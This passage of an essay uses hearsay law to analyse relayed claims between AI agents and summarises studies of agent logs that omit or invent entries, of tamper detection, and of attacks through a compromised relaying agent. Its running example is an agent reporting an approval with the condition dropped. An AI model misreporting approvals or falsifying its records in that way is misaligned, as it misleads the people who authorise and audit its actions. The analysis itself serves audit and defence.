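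The other limit concerns motive. *Palmer v. Hoffman* (Douglas, 1943) arose from a collision at a Massachusetts railway crossing on the night of December 25, 1940. Two days later, an assistant superintendent of the railway and a state official interviewed the train's engineer, who died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered his signed statement as evidence, arguing that he had signed it in the regular course of business.

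The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's refusal to admit the engineer's statement. The committee summarized the statement as being for "litigating, not railroading". The appeals court had gone further and called it "dripping with motivations to misrepresent". Judge Clark dissented from the appeals court's decision, objecting that courts could exclude almost any grocer's account book on that basis. A grocer also gains from what is recorded in the book. The committee took his point seriously and concluded that no formula would give good results in every case, so it chose to admit routine records but let judges exclude untrustworthy ones.

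An AI agent produces both kinds of record. The same program logs the agent's work as it happens, whether the task goes well or badly. If an auditor later asks the planning agent why it reported Dana's approval, the answer will resemble the engineer's statement, because the agent will be writing after the event for an inquiry into its own conduct. A company should keep the two kinds of record separate and give the later explanation much less weight.

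Judge Clark's objection also applies to agents. The planning agent sent its message to get an invoice paid, and agents send nearly all their messages to get something done. A receiving agent that rejected every report sent for a purpose would therefore reject almost all of them.

### What happened when researchers checked agents' logs

An agent's log looks much like a business record. The program makes the entries at the time of the events and as a regular practice, an engineer could testify to how it works, and the committee meant the exception to include electronic storage. The trustworthiness condition is harder to judge in the abstract. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who was not present at an agent's run can check the record of it.

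That record usually comes from the harness, the program that passes messages to and from the model, carries out its tool calls (requests to run a command or edit a file, for example), and notes what happened. Dai and colleagues call a record hearsay if no one but its writer vouches for it. Their definition is closer to the worry in *Palmer v. Hoffman* than to the legal meaning of hearsay, which can also include an outsider's note.

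They first examined sixteen agent frameworks for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None had one. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and three kept a log that the framework wrote itself and could only add to. A language model made these judgements from the source code, citing a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen and also found no framework that passed. Human annotators checked a sample of the audit's other judgements, but not these.

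Engineers often protect a log with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text changes. Each entry in the chain includes the fingerprint of the one before, so a later edit breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding harness called aider, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, as designed, because nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them.

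Some records were also misleading without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, or sent a call with an unsupported argument, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Across 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

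Those gaps matter for a companion exception, Rule 803(7), which lets a party use the absence of an entry to show that something did not happen, if the organization regularly recorded such things. Similarly, a payment agent that finds no message in the log from Dana cancelling a payment would assume she did not cancel it. That inference is unreliable if the log is incomplete. Routine gives some protection against a human bookkeeper's occasional slips, but a faulty program may omit the same kind of entry every time.

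### Readers who could not tell what supported them

To test whether a careful reader would still notice that something was wrong, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses on fourteen coding tasks. Eight re-created failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems. Each run lasted at most seven minutes. The main set was 140 runs with the model Claude Sonnet 5, and the researchers repeated the work with DeepSeek V4 Pro (140 runs) and GPT-5.5 (84 runs, on three of the harnesses).

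Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro then each read the main set's records one at a time. They also received the output of the failing test before the run and the changes to the code at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault it was working on, say whether anyone had altered the record, and quote the passages they relied on. A mechanical rule then determined who had written each quoted passage.

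The readers named the fault in 91%, 74% and 81% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how many of their quotations were corroborated. Dai and colleagues counted a quotation as corroborated if it came from anything except the agent's own narration. This test is lenient because it includes tool output that the harness filed. By that test, 69% of Claude's quotations were corroborated, 41% of Gemini's and 48% of DeepSeek's. The models' own estimates were higher by 18, 55 and 46 percentage points. Before the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers predicted that Claude's estimate for those runs would be at least 10 points too high, and it was 30 points too high.

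A payment agent with the same weakness could read "Dana has approved" in the planning agent's message, find the same sentence in the planning agent's log, and mistake them for two separate sources.

The readers were not much better at detecting changes. The researchers removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records, and filtered out changes that were too easy to spot. Claude flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the untouched ones. DeepSeek also caught 49% but wrongly flagged 20% of the untouched records, and Gemini caught 85% but wrongly flagged 42%. Three human annotators, deciding by majority vote, caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether records were faithful, neither could distinguish records with a missing reply from faithful ones. A stronger model might do better, but a reader with a single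 account has nothing to compare it with.

### A second writer

Dai and colleagues' remedy was to have a separate program, outside the harness's control, keep its own ledger. A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so they placed the logging at those two points and recorded every request, reply, file change and program started. Mechanical checks then compared the ledger with the harness's record, treating entries found only in the ledger as omissions and entries found only in the record as inventions or changes.

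These checks caught all 28 false records that the hash chain had passed. The most convincing test used the GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers fixed every rule before those records existed. The checks reported 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. The gaps they reported in 15 of the 84 were real omissions by SWE-agent. In an earlier test on the DeepSeek runs, the checks found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to 1 only after the researchers added exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading the records.

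The researchers also gave a model the rules and asked it to get something invented past the checks. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded until the researchers changed one line of code. In another test, a harness showed the model a false test result and put the same result in the record, so it also appeared in the half of the ledger that records model traffic. The other half had recorded that the test program ended in failure, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

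All of this concerned short coding tasks on a system run by a single operator. No outside writer witnessed the prompts that the harness wrote, so the check for inventions skipped them and missed one in the DeepSeek runs that was in a user's prompt. Dana's approval would also enter the system through a prompt written by the harness, so a ledger between the harness and the model would record whatever text the harness attributed to her, even if she hadn't written it.

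### An independent record of what Dana wrote

The payment agent therefore needs an independent record, one not written by the agent whose conduct or claim is in question. The best place to record Dana's approval is where her message enters the company's systems, before any agent has handled it. The chat service or mail server could store her exact words with the time and her account name, and let agents read the entry but not write or delete it.

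*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case of this kind. A firm announces that a person approves every external email its agent sends. One email goes to a press address after a user clicks a confirmation in the agent's chat window, and the agent logs the click. The mail gateway confirms that the email left. But the firm's policy requires prior approval on a separate authorization server, for that recipient and that attachment, and the server has no record of it. The agent's log looks like proof of approval, but if the server's log is complete, the firm broke its own policy.

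Zhao distinguishes that completeness from integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the entries. Signatures and hash chains help with integrity but not with completeness, because "no field reveals an event that was never written". To test completeness, an auditor needs another record that every relevant action must pass through. For payments, the company could use the bank's statement and match each payment on it to a stored message from Dana. A payment without a matching message would show either that the message store has a gap or that an agent paid without approval.

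An independent record can still contain false statements. The stored message proves that someone using Dana's account typed the words, but not what she understood when she typed them. The operator might also rewrite a record it controls. Dai and colleagues partly addressed this risk by fetching the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and the copies matched their ledger exactly.

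### Which reasons carry over

The table sets the reasons behind each exception, and the limits on it, beside their nearest counterparts among AI agents.

| Exception | Reason or limit | Agent counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present sense impression | No time to invent | The agent reports within seconds | Fails: a model can invent an approval as fast as it reports a real one |
| Present sense impression | No time to forget | The agent still has the principal's exact words in its context | Holds, but an exact copy is better at any age |
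| Present sense impression | The speaker perceived the event | The agent received the principal's message directly | Holds, and rules out the planning agent |
| Present sense impression | The listener could check (no longer required) | The receiving agent can open the stored message | Holds, and makes the report itself largely unnecessary |
| Business record | Routine produces precision | The same program logs every step | Holds in part: a fault in the program repeats |
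| Business record | Duty to be accurate | Instructions and training | Unproven without measured error rates |
| Business record | The business relies on the record | The company acts on its logs | Holds only where errors come to light |
| Business record | Informants must have a duty to the business (*Johnson v. Lutz*) | The log names the source of each statement | Holds |
| Business record | Records made for a dispute are suspect (*Palmer v. Hoffman*) | The agent explains itself after a challenge | Holds |

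Companies should probably reverse the burden in Rule 803(6), which makes the opponent show that a routine record is untrustworthy. Whoever supplies an agent's log would instead have to show that something outside the agent confirms it, at least for payments and other actions that are hard to undo. The court's rule is reasonable when the opponent has lawyers, time and the power to question the custodian. A payment agent has only the log and a few seconds, and the models and people in Dai and colleagues' study did badly with far more to read.

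## The case for admitting second-hand claims and grading their weight

The planning agent's message is weak evidence that Dana approved the payment, but it is probably better than nothing, because agents presumably send such messages more often when somebody has approved an invoice than when nobody has. A payment agent that excludes the message loses that information. It could instead give the message some weight, but less than Dana's own words.

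Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and law reformer, made the general argument in his *Rationale of Judicial Evidence* (1827): "exclude evidence, you exclude justice." He accepted that second-hand evidence was inferior and called it "makeshift". He thought courts should question the original speaker when they could, and otherwise hear the report and allow for its weakness. He also proposed a numbered scale on which witnesses could mark how sure they were. English courts never adopted the scale, but in civil cases they now follow something close to his advice on hearsay.

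### Six factors and no fixed discount

Under the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, courts in England and Wales no longer exclude evidence in civil cases merely because it is hearsay. Section 1, in vLex's text of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995*, extends this to "hearsay of whatever degree", so a report that passed through five people comes in as readily as one that passed through two. Section 4 then tells the court to consider anything that bears on the reliability of the evidence, and it names six factors in particular:

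- whether the party could reasonably have produced the original speaker as a witness
- whether the speaker made the statement at the time of the events it describes
- whether the evidence involves multiple hearsay
- whether anyone involved had a motive to conceal or misrepresent matters
- whether the original statement was an edited account, or the speaker made it with someone else or for a particular purpose
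- whether the circumstances suggest an attempt to prevent a proper evaluation of its weight

The Act does not rank these factors or assign them numerical weights. It refers to "the weight (if any)" of hearsay, so a court can hear a statement and give it no weight.

The Dana message is weak on the first factor. Dana works for the company and her stored message can be retrieved with one database query, so a court would ask why it was being given a summary instead. The message is also weak on the third factor because it passed through two relaying agents. Nothing about it suggests an attempt to prevent proper evaluation, though that would change if the planning agent had added that the payment was urgent and nobody needed to look at the log.

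The payment agent needs to know whether legal has signed off. Dana's message is no evidence that it has, because she wrote it when the sign-off was still to come. The message was contemporaneous with her own approval, which she gave by writing it, but it would be a mistake to count that timing as support for the claim that legal signed off.

Dana had no motive to misstate her own wishes, and the planning agent could get them wrong without any motive to do so. Motive would matter more if some of the wording came from Ortega's invoice.

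The factor about edited accounts fits this message best, with a small adjustment. Under the Act, the question is whether the original statement was edited. Dana's was not, and the harm came from the planning agent shortening it later. A company that adopted the Act's list would have to check whether a message was edited each time it was relayed.

Guidance for coroners, who investigate unexplained deaths, recommends the same factors. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Law Sheets No 4 Hearsay Evidence* (2020) also warns coroners against relying heavily on statements "tinged with false motives". A coroner, like a payment agent, often has no jury to weigh the evidence.

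Section 2 of the *Civil Evidence Act 1995* requires a party to give notice that it will rely on hearsay and to supply details on request, as far as is reasonable and practicable. This rule would be easy to copy for AI agents. The planning agent would write "The intake agent reports that Dana approved" and attach a reference to that report. The payment agent would then at least have a record of how many links to discount for.

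### A stricter test for multiple hearsay in criminal trials

English criminal courts can also weigh hearsay case by case, but they treat multiple hearsay more strictly. According to the official notes to the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, a judge can admit a hearsay statement that fits no other category if that is in the interests of justice. The judge considers factors such as the speaker's credibility, the circumstances of the statement, and how far the other side can challenge it.

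Section 121 (*Additional requirement for admissibility of multiple hearsay*) applies when a party uses one hearsay statement to prove that somebody made an earlier one. The court can admit the later statement for that purpose only if either statement qualifies under certain other sections, such as the one on business documents, if all the parties agree, or if the court finds the value of the evidence "so high" that the interests of justice require its admission. The notes reserve that last route for exceptional circumstances. In 2008 the Court of Appeal required a trial judge to apply this more onerous test to multiple hearsay, according to LCCSA's *R v Kevin Scorah* (2008), a case summary from a London solicitors' association.

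More links therefore reduce a statement's weight in an English civil case but can make it inadmissible in a criminal one, presumably because a criminal defendant has more to lose.

The English business documents rule is more generous than the American Rule 805, which requires every link in the chain to qualify separately. It allows information to pass through several people if the first may reasonably be supposed to have had personal knowledge of it and each of the others received it in the course of business. If agents counted as people, the planning agent's written message might qualify. A judge could still exclude it if its contents, its source or the way it was supplied gave reason to doubt it.

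English law also requires the judge to stop a case, even after the jury has heard the evidence, if the case against the defendant depends wholly or partly on hearsay so unconvincing that a conviction would be unsafe. A system that admits relayed claims can likewise refuse to make a payment when the only support for it turns out to be weak.

### Threshold reliability in Canada

Canadian courts presume that hearsay is inadmissible, but they admit a statement outside the traditional exceptions if it is necessary and sufficiently reliable. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Khelawon* (2006) describes two main ways to meet the reliability requirement. The circumstances may leave no real concern about whether the statement is true, or the court may be able to test it without the speaker having been cross-examined when the statement was made. The judge decides only whether the statement passes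 this threshold, and whoever decides the facts then determines how much weight it deserves.

The case began in 1999, when a cook at a retirement home found a resident badly injured. The resident told her, and later the police on video, that the manager had beaten him and threatened to kill him. He died before the trial, so the statement was clearly necessary. The Court still held it inadmissible because he might not have been mentally competent, the cook might have influenced him, and his injuries might have come from a fall. The trial judge had relied heavily on the striking similarity between his statement and those of other residents, but the Court found that the other statements had even greater problems and could not support his. It also noted that a commissioner could have taken his evidence while he was alive, with the accused or a lawyer present. A company has a similar chance to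 preserve evidence when Dana types her message, and it loses that chance if it keeps only a summary.

In a later case, *R. v. Bradshaw*, the court had to decide what kind of supporting evidence can help a statement meet the threshold. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Bulletin of Proceedings* (2017), a man suspected of two murders first told an undercover officer that he had shot both victims. He then told a second officer that he had shot one and Bradshaw the other. Finally, he re-enacted the killings for the police on video and implicated Bradshaw in both. He refused to give sworn testimony at Bradshaw's trial, and the prosecution offered the video instead.

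The majority told judges to identify the parts of the statement that matter and the specific hearsay dangers they raise. Judges should then consider other explanations for the statement, even speculative ones, and ask whether the supporting evidence rules them out, leaving the speaker's truthfulness or accuracy as the "only likely explanation". The forensic evidence and the weather that night matched the man's account, but he would have known those details whether or not Bradshaw took part. This evidence did not rule out a lie about Bradshaw, so the majority held that the jury should not have seen the video.

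By the same reasoning, some accurate details in the Dana message do little to show that the approval is complete. Suppose the payment agent checks the invoice number, the amount and Dana's job title, and all are correct. The planning agent would probably have got them right even if it had dropped her condition. The payment agent needs evidence that would be unlikely to exist unless the approval were complete, such as a sign-off recorded by the legal department.

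The *Bradshaw* majority also thought warning the jury would not cure the problem, because a warning doesn't help people who have no way to evaluate a statement. A system prompt that tells a payment agent to "treat relayed approvals with caution" has the same defect if the agent has no error rates and no access to the log.

Two judges dissented. They would have let partial signs of truth and partial means of testing count together, and complained that the majority had created "a threshold test within the threshold test". Later cases have kept the standard high. In *R. v. Furey* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada wrote that it had "never said that reliability becomes more flexible as necessity increases". Similarly, if a payment agent cannot reach Dana because she is on a flight, its greater need for the planning agent's message does not make that message more reliable.

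The standard is still difficult to apply. In *R. v. Charles* (2024), all seven judges used the *Bradshaw* approach, according to Law360 Canada's *Split SCC quashes convictions, orders new trial*. But they split four to three over whether the results of a search supported a witness's statement, as a brief from the Supreme Court of Canada shows. This partly supports the American drafters' fear that weighing statements one by one makes rulings hard to predict.

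### The American residual exception

American federal courts have a narrower version of the same idea in the catch-all exception, now *Rule 807*. It lets a court admit hearsay that fits none of the listed exceptions if sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness support it and it is more probative than any other evidence the party can reasonably obtain. The party must also notify the other side. Smith (2019), in *Revisions to the Residual Exception Contained in Federal Rule of Evidence 807*, quotes a federal appeals court calling the exception "used only rarely, in truly exceptional cases."

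Until 2019, a statement offered under the residual hearsay exception needed guarantees of trustworthiness "equivalent" to those of the listed exceptions. The drafting committee dropped that comparison because the listed exceptions vary too much in strength, and some don't depend on reliability at all. Courts must now assess trustworthiness directly and consider any corroborating evidence.

Dana's relayed message would fail this test however trustworthy it was, because her original stored message is more probative and easy to obtain. The rule also leaves out the main danger in an AI relay, which in this case is an error by the planning agent. When a witness repeats someone else's words in court, the judge must ignore the witness's own credibility because the jury assesses it. The payment agent has no jury, so it must assess the planning agent's reliability itself.

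### How much each relay takes away

None of these rules gives a number for the discount, but one can be calculated using probability theory if the error rates are known. The claim counts as true if Dana approved the payment with no unmet condition, and as false otherwise. This example uses invented rates. An agent that receives an approval reports approval with probability 0.98, and an agent that receives anything else, including a conditional approval, wrongly reports approval with probability 0.05.

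A report from one relaying agent is then 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. This likelihood ratio measures how strongly the report supports the claim.

Now a second agent receives only the first agent's report. If Dana approved, the second agent can report approval in two ways. Both agents may have passed the message on correctly, with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, or the first may have lost the approval and the second wrongly reported one anyway, with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The total probability is 0.9614.

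If Dana did not approve, the first agent may have made the mistake and the second passed it on (0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049), or the first may have been right and the second made the mistake (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The total is 0.0965, and the likelihood ratio falls to 0.9614 / 0.0965, or about 10.0.

The same step works for a chain of any length. Let *x*ₙ be the probability that agent *n* reports approval. Then:

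*x*ₙ₊₁ = 0.98 *x*ₙ + 0.05 (1 − *x*ₙ) = 0.05 + 0.93 *x*ₙ

Starting with *x*₀ = 1 gives the probabilities if Dana approved, and starting with *x*₀ = 0 gives them if she didn't. The likelihood ratio is the first result divided by the second. The payment agent multiplies this ratio by the odds of approval before the message arrived, then converts the new odds to a probability. A prior probability of 0.1 means odds of 1 to 9, so a ratio of 10.0 raises the odds to about 1.11 to 1, which is a probability of 0.53.

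| Relaying agents | Reports approval if Dana approved | Reports approval if she didn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a prior of 0.5 | Probability from a prior of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.050 | 19.6 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.961 | 0.097 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.944 | 0.140 | 6.8 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.853 | 0.369 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Dana's message passed through two relaying agents, so the second row applies. Weighing the message would raise a payment agent's probability of approval from 0.5 to 0.91, or from 0.1 to 0.53, depending on its prior. The agent would lose that large increase if it excluded the message, though how probable an approval must be before it pays is a separate decision.

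The gap between the two reporting probabilities shrinks by 7% with each relay. In a very long chain, the last agent would report approval about 71% of the time whatever Dana had written, so its report would be worthless as evidence.

Multiplying the accuracy figures understates the discount. Three relays at 0.98 give 0.94, but from a prior of 0.1, the probability of approval after three relays is only 0.43, because false approvals accumulate along the chain and most of the invoices had no approval to begin with. For this reason, David Schum's *The Evidential Foundations of Probabilistic Reasoning* (1994), which covers chains of inference, treats a source's hit rate and false-positive rate as separate quantities. Here the false-approval rate matters far more. Cutting the hit rate from 0.98 to 0.90 lowers the one-relay ratio only from 19.6 to 18, but doubling the false-approval rate to 0.10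 halves the ratio.

Richard Friedman's "Route Analysis of Credibility and Hearsay" (1987) asks how a speaker could have come to make a statement if it were true, and how if it were false. The second question helps to break the false-approval rate down by cause. Suppose that 3 of its 5 percentage points come from dropped conditions, 1 from lines attributed to the wrong person and 1 from invention. Making the intake agent copy every condition into a separate field that later agents could not edit would eliminate the errors from dropped conditions. The false-approval rate would fall to 0.02 and the one-relay ratio would rise to 49, which would raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.84. We could not make such an estimate for a general instruction to be more careful.

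The calculation assumes that each message is either an approval or not, and that the first agent reads Dana's own words. It also assumes that every agent has the same two error rates, which depend only on the message it received, not on the invoice, the amount or what happened earlier in the chain. It ignores the possibility that an agent sends nothing.

### Repetition is not corroboration

Suppose the payment agent receives a second message saying that Dana approved. If the two senders each read her original words and made their errors independently, the payment agent can multiply the likelihood ratios of their messages. With a prior of 0.1, the combined ratio of 19.6 × 19.6, or about 384, gives a 0.98 probability that Dana approved.

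If the second message is only a copy of the first, the probability stays at 0.69, because the copy would have arrived whether or not the first was accurate. The planning agent could send its message 50 times, or also write it into a log and a task summary, without making it any more likely that Dana approved.

Reports that share part of their history fall between these extremes. Suppose two agents read the intake agent's report, and each independently tells the payment agent that Dana approved. Their combined likelihood ratio is 18.7, which gives a probability of 0.67. That is better than the 0.53 from a single two-relay report, because each agent provides a check on the other. But neither can detect an error by the intake agent. Even a hundred such reports could not raise the ratio above 19.6, the value of the intake agent's own report.

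A payment agent therefore has to trace reports to their sources before counting them. Different wording is weak evidence of separate sources, since two language models can easily paraphrase the same source differently.

### Grading a chain by its weakest link

A company that doesn't know its agents' error rates could sort them into broad grades instead. *Grading the Narrators* (Ali Zahid Raja, July 2026) borrows a method from scholars of hadith, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Those scholars recorded each report with the full chain of people who had passed it on, and kept records of each person's integrity and precision.

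In *Grading the Narrators*, a narrator is anything that originates, changes or passes on a claim, such as a document, a program that extracts text or a particular version of a model. The system rates each narrator as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, separately for each subject. A new version of a model starts without a grade. A single chain of narrators takes the grade of its worst narrator, and a chain with a missing step cannot rank above weak.

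The scheme also distinguishes summaries from exact quotations, which suits the Dana message. Hadith scholars often held people who passed on the meaning of a report to a stricter standard than people who passed on its exact words. Similarly, the scheme treats a summary as a step that can lose information. If one agent drops a condition, no later agent can restore it, however capable.

A separate check compares the content of a claim with what the system already holds. If a claim from a reliable chain contradicts the existing record, a person reviews it. If the chain is weak, the system quarantines the claim. A claim from a weak chain that contradicts nothing still has to wait for better support. Support from another chain can raise a claim's grade, but only up to a limit, and only if at least one supporting chain meets a minimum grade itself. The Canadian court similarly refused to let the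 other residents' doubtful statements support the dead man's.

Under the probability calculation, a chain's likelihood ratio can't exceed that of its weakest agent, as long as each agent is more likely to report approval when it has received approval than when it hasn't. Suppose one agent wrongly reports approval 20% of the time and has a likelihood ratio of 4.9. A chain of that agent and one of the better agents has a ratio of about 4.0 or 4.1, depending on their order.

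But a ceiling can be a poor estimate for a long chain. Under the weakest-link rule, a chain of ten equally good agents gets the same grade as a single agent, although the likelihood ratio has fallen from 19.6 to 2.3. *Grading the Narrators* similarly concedes that two passes through the same narrator are worse than one if the step loses information, but the software records the repetition without yet penalizing it. A company that used grades could also limit the number of paraphrases.

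### The test on 20,000 claims

Raja tested the scheme on 20,000 claims that a language model had extracted from physics textbooks. He created four narrators, two that extracted text and two that processed it, and gave them fault rates of 1%, 2%, 15% and 18%. The faults included swapped digits, flipped signs and dropped negations. The system learned the narrators' grades from 30% of the claims, and Raja tested its decisions on the remaining 14,001.

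The system quarantined all 4,057 claims whose chain included a rejected narrator. This shows that the software applied its rule, but not that the grades were right. The grades were right for three of the four narrators. The system identified the narrator with a 15% fault rate, which had started without a grade, and rejected it in 49 of 50 combinations of subject and trial run.

It missed the worst of the four narrators, the one with the 18% fault rate, because that narrator appeared too rarely in the learning set to get a grade on any subject. The same could easily happen in Dana's company, where an agent that steps in only when another fails might handle very few approvals. A missing grade should therefore count as a warning.

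The scheme was also extremely cautious. None of the claims it released contained an inserted fault, but it released no more than 4.8% of claims in the main comparison. Its content check was inconclusive for most ordinary prose, so most claims went to human review. A payment system this strict would send nearly every invoice to a person. In one test, gathering more evidence about the narrators reduced the share released from 10.0% to 5.9%, because the grading rule penalized reliable narrators too heavily.

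### Where the error rates come from

Critics can fairly object that nobody knows the numbers this method needs. A court has no error rate for a witness, and a company has none for a new agent. Writing a guessed rate to two decimal places can make it look measured. The prior is also uncertain, because the share of invoices with full approval may depend on the supplier, the amount and the time of year.

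Agents are at least easier to test than witnesses. Dana's company could regularly compare a sample of the planning agent's reports with the stored messages behind them. If the agent never reported an approval in 59 cases where none had been given, the company could rule out a false-approval rate above 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 299 cases without a mistake. Those figures assume that the test cases resemble the ones the agent will meet, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changed.

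Even a rough range for the false-approval rate can be useful. From a prior of 0.1, a one-relay report gives a probability of 0.92 if the rate is 1%, and 0.52 if it is 10%. If the payment agent would decide the same way at both ends, it doesn't need a better estimate; otherwise, it should look up Dana's message.

Excluding a claim because a link fails to qualify also depends on a belief about how often such links go wrong, although nobody has to write the belief down. But a fixed rule requires that judgement only once, and it may be the better choice if jurors or language models turn out to be bad at discounting second-hand claims.

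### An adversary who chooses the link

Error rates from ordinary use describe accidents, but fraud is not random. Suppose an attacker controls the relaying agent for one in twenty of the invoices that lack approval, and makes it report approval each time. The overall false-approval rate rises from 5% to 9.75%, and the one-relay ratio falls to about 10. Even that average overstates the evidence for the most valuable invoices, because the attacker will target them. For those, the agent may report approval whatever Dana wrote, so its message is no evidence that Dana approved.

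A good record offers little protection against this. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compared six ways for agents to establish trust, including their own claims, reputation and cryptographic proof. They concluded that an agent's claims about itself are brittle when someone is trying to deceive, and that reputation is open to collusion, false feedback and agents that escape a bad reputation by taking a new identity. An agent may also behave well only until it has earned trust, or an attacker may manipulate an honest agent through text in its input. *Grading the Narrators* can reject a source caught planting instructions, but it does not address collusion among agents.

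Defenders of graded weight can concede most of this. Hu and Rong found that no single mechanism was enough, and recommended requiring proof or a financial stake before high-impact actions, with reputation as a supplement. In Dana's company, the payment agent could use graded reports to decide which invoices to prepare, which to query and which to check first. It would still require her stored message before it released money, so an attacker would also have to falsify the message store.

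### Errors that copies of one model share

The calculation for two independent reports may be the least reliable, because many of a company's agents are likely to run on the same model. If an awkward sentence misleads one copy, it will probably mislead another. Suppose that when one agent wrongly reports approval, a second agent reading the same message makes the same mistake 50% of the time instead of 5%. Two reports of approval then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 38, not 384, and raise a prior of 0.1 to 0.81 instead of 0.98.

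Hadith scholars counted chains as less independent when several passed through one pivotal narrator. *Grading the Narrators* applies this idea by checking whether two chains share a narrator, a model family or an original source. In one trial, its software upgraded all 603 matched pairs of statements it evaluated from English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia, and it correctly refused to upgrade in eight control cases, including one with a shared model family. Simple English articles are often simplified versions of the English ones, so the trial tests the software more than it tests real independence. Two sources that repeat the same inherited mistake would still pass the check.

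A cautious company could count all agents that run on one model family as a single source until tests showed otherwise. This would sometimes undervalue real agreement, but usually it would just mean checking the message store one more time.

Within a single chain, shared errors can make the calculated discount too large. If both relaying agents would wrongly report exactly the same 5% of unapproved invoices as approved, the second agent would add no new false approvals, and the likelihood ratio would stay near 19.6 instead of falling to 10.0. A company that measured its agents one at a time would miss this, so it would do better to test the whole chain by comparing what Dana wrote with what the payment agent received.

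## The case that a messenger's word cannot prove the messenger's authority

On this view, hearsay is an incomplete model for relayed claims, because a report of Dana's approval can be accurate in every word and still leave the payment agent without permission to pay. An approval is an act as well as a statement, and it permits a payment only if the company gave Dana the power to approve it. Excluding a report and discounting it both address doubt about what Dana said, not whether she had that power. A company that measured how often its chain of agents reports an approval she never gave would therefore have examined only part of the problem.

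### Words that grant permission

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin described utterances that perform an act. When someone says "I name this ship" at a launch in the right circumstances, the words give the ship its name, so it makes little sense to ask whether they are true. They can still fail. In one of Austin's examples, a man smashes the bottle against a ship and declares that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*, but nobody chose him to name it. Even if bystanders reported his words perfectly, the ship would not have that name.

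The committee that drafted the federal rules excluded from hearsay a statement that "itself affects the legal rights of the parties". Lawyers call such statements operative words or verbal acts. Law teachers often illustrate this with *Hanson v. Johnson*, a Minnesota case from 1924. A landowner was entitled to two-fifths of his tenant's corn, and the tenant pointed to certain cribs and told him that the corn in them was the landowner's share. A bank with a mortgage on the tenant's share later had that corn sold, and the landowner sued. The court let the landowner prove what the tenant had said, because the words had divided the crop.

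Dana's words "I approve" work the same way. They are not hearsay when offered to show that she gave approval. Two of the hearsay dangers, faulty memory and insincerity, also largely disappear, because Dana has still approved the invoice even if she misremembers it or privately thinks the price is too high. Ambiguity remains a danger, because she may have approved less than someone thinks.

The planning agent's sentence, "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice," doesn't have this advantage. It describes permission that Dana supposedly gave, just as "he apologized" describes an apology without being one. The payment agent would be relying on that description being true, so all the dangers of hearsay apply.

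The planning agent can also say things that have an effect of their own, if the company has given it that power. The table separates these possibilities.

| Words | Effect | What the payment agent has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Dana: "Pay the Ortega invoice once legal has signed off" | Permits payment on a condition | Dana wrote this, she may approve this invoice, and legal has signed off |
| Planning agent: "Dana has approved payment of the Ortega invoice" | Describes a permission | The same three things, because the report adds no power of its own |
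| Planning agent: "Pay the Ortega invoice" | Orders payment, if the planning agent may do so | The company lets the planning agent order payments of this kind |
| Planning agent: "I may approve invoices for Dana" | Describes a power | Dana or the company gave the planning agent that power, and was entitled to |

The last row is the most troublesome, since the agent that claims the power is also the only source for the claim.

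### Rule 801(d)(2) and *Bourjaily v. United States*

Courts have faced this problem with people who claim to speak for someone else. Rule 801(d)(2) lets a party use its opponent's own statements against it. It also covers statements by people the opponent authorized to speak on the subject, by its agents and employees on matters within the scope of their jobs, and by its coconspirators in furtherance of the conspiracy.

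In a suit against Dana's company, Ortega might offer an email in which a man called Lee wrote, "I handle supplier accounts for the company, and we owe you this money." Ortega can use the email under this rule only if Lee had such a role, and the email is some evidence that he did. But under the last sentence of the rule, reproduced in Justia's *Rule 801*, the statement "must be considered but does not by itself establish the declarant's authority". Ortega therefore needs evidence besides Lee's description of his job, such as a staff directory or earlier letters from Lee that the company honored.

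The older law was stricter. According to a treatise chapter on vLex, a party at common law had to prove the speaker's authority entirely with evidence other than the statement itself. The Supreme Court applied a similar rule to conspirators' statements in *Glasser v. United States* (1942), concerned that hearsay would otherwise "lift itself by its own bootstraps". Lawyers came to call this the bootstrapping rule.

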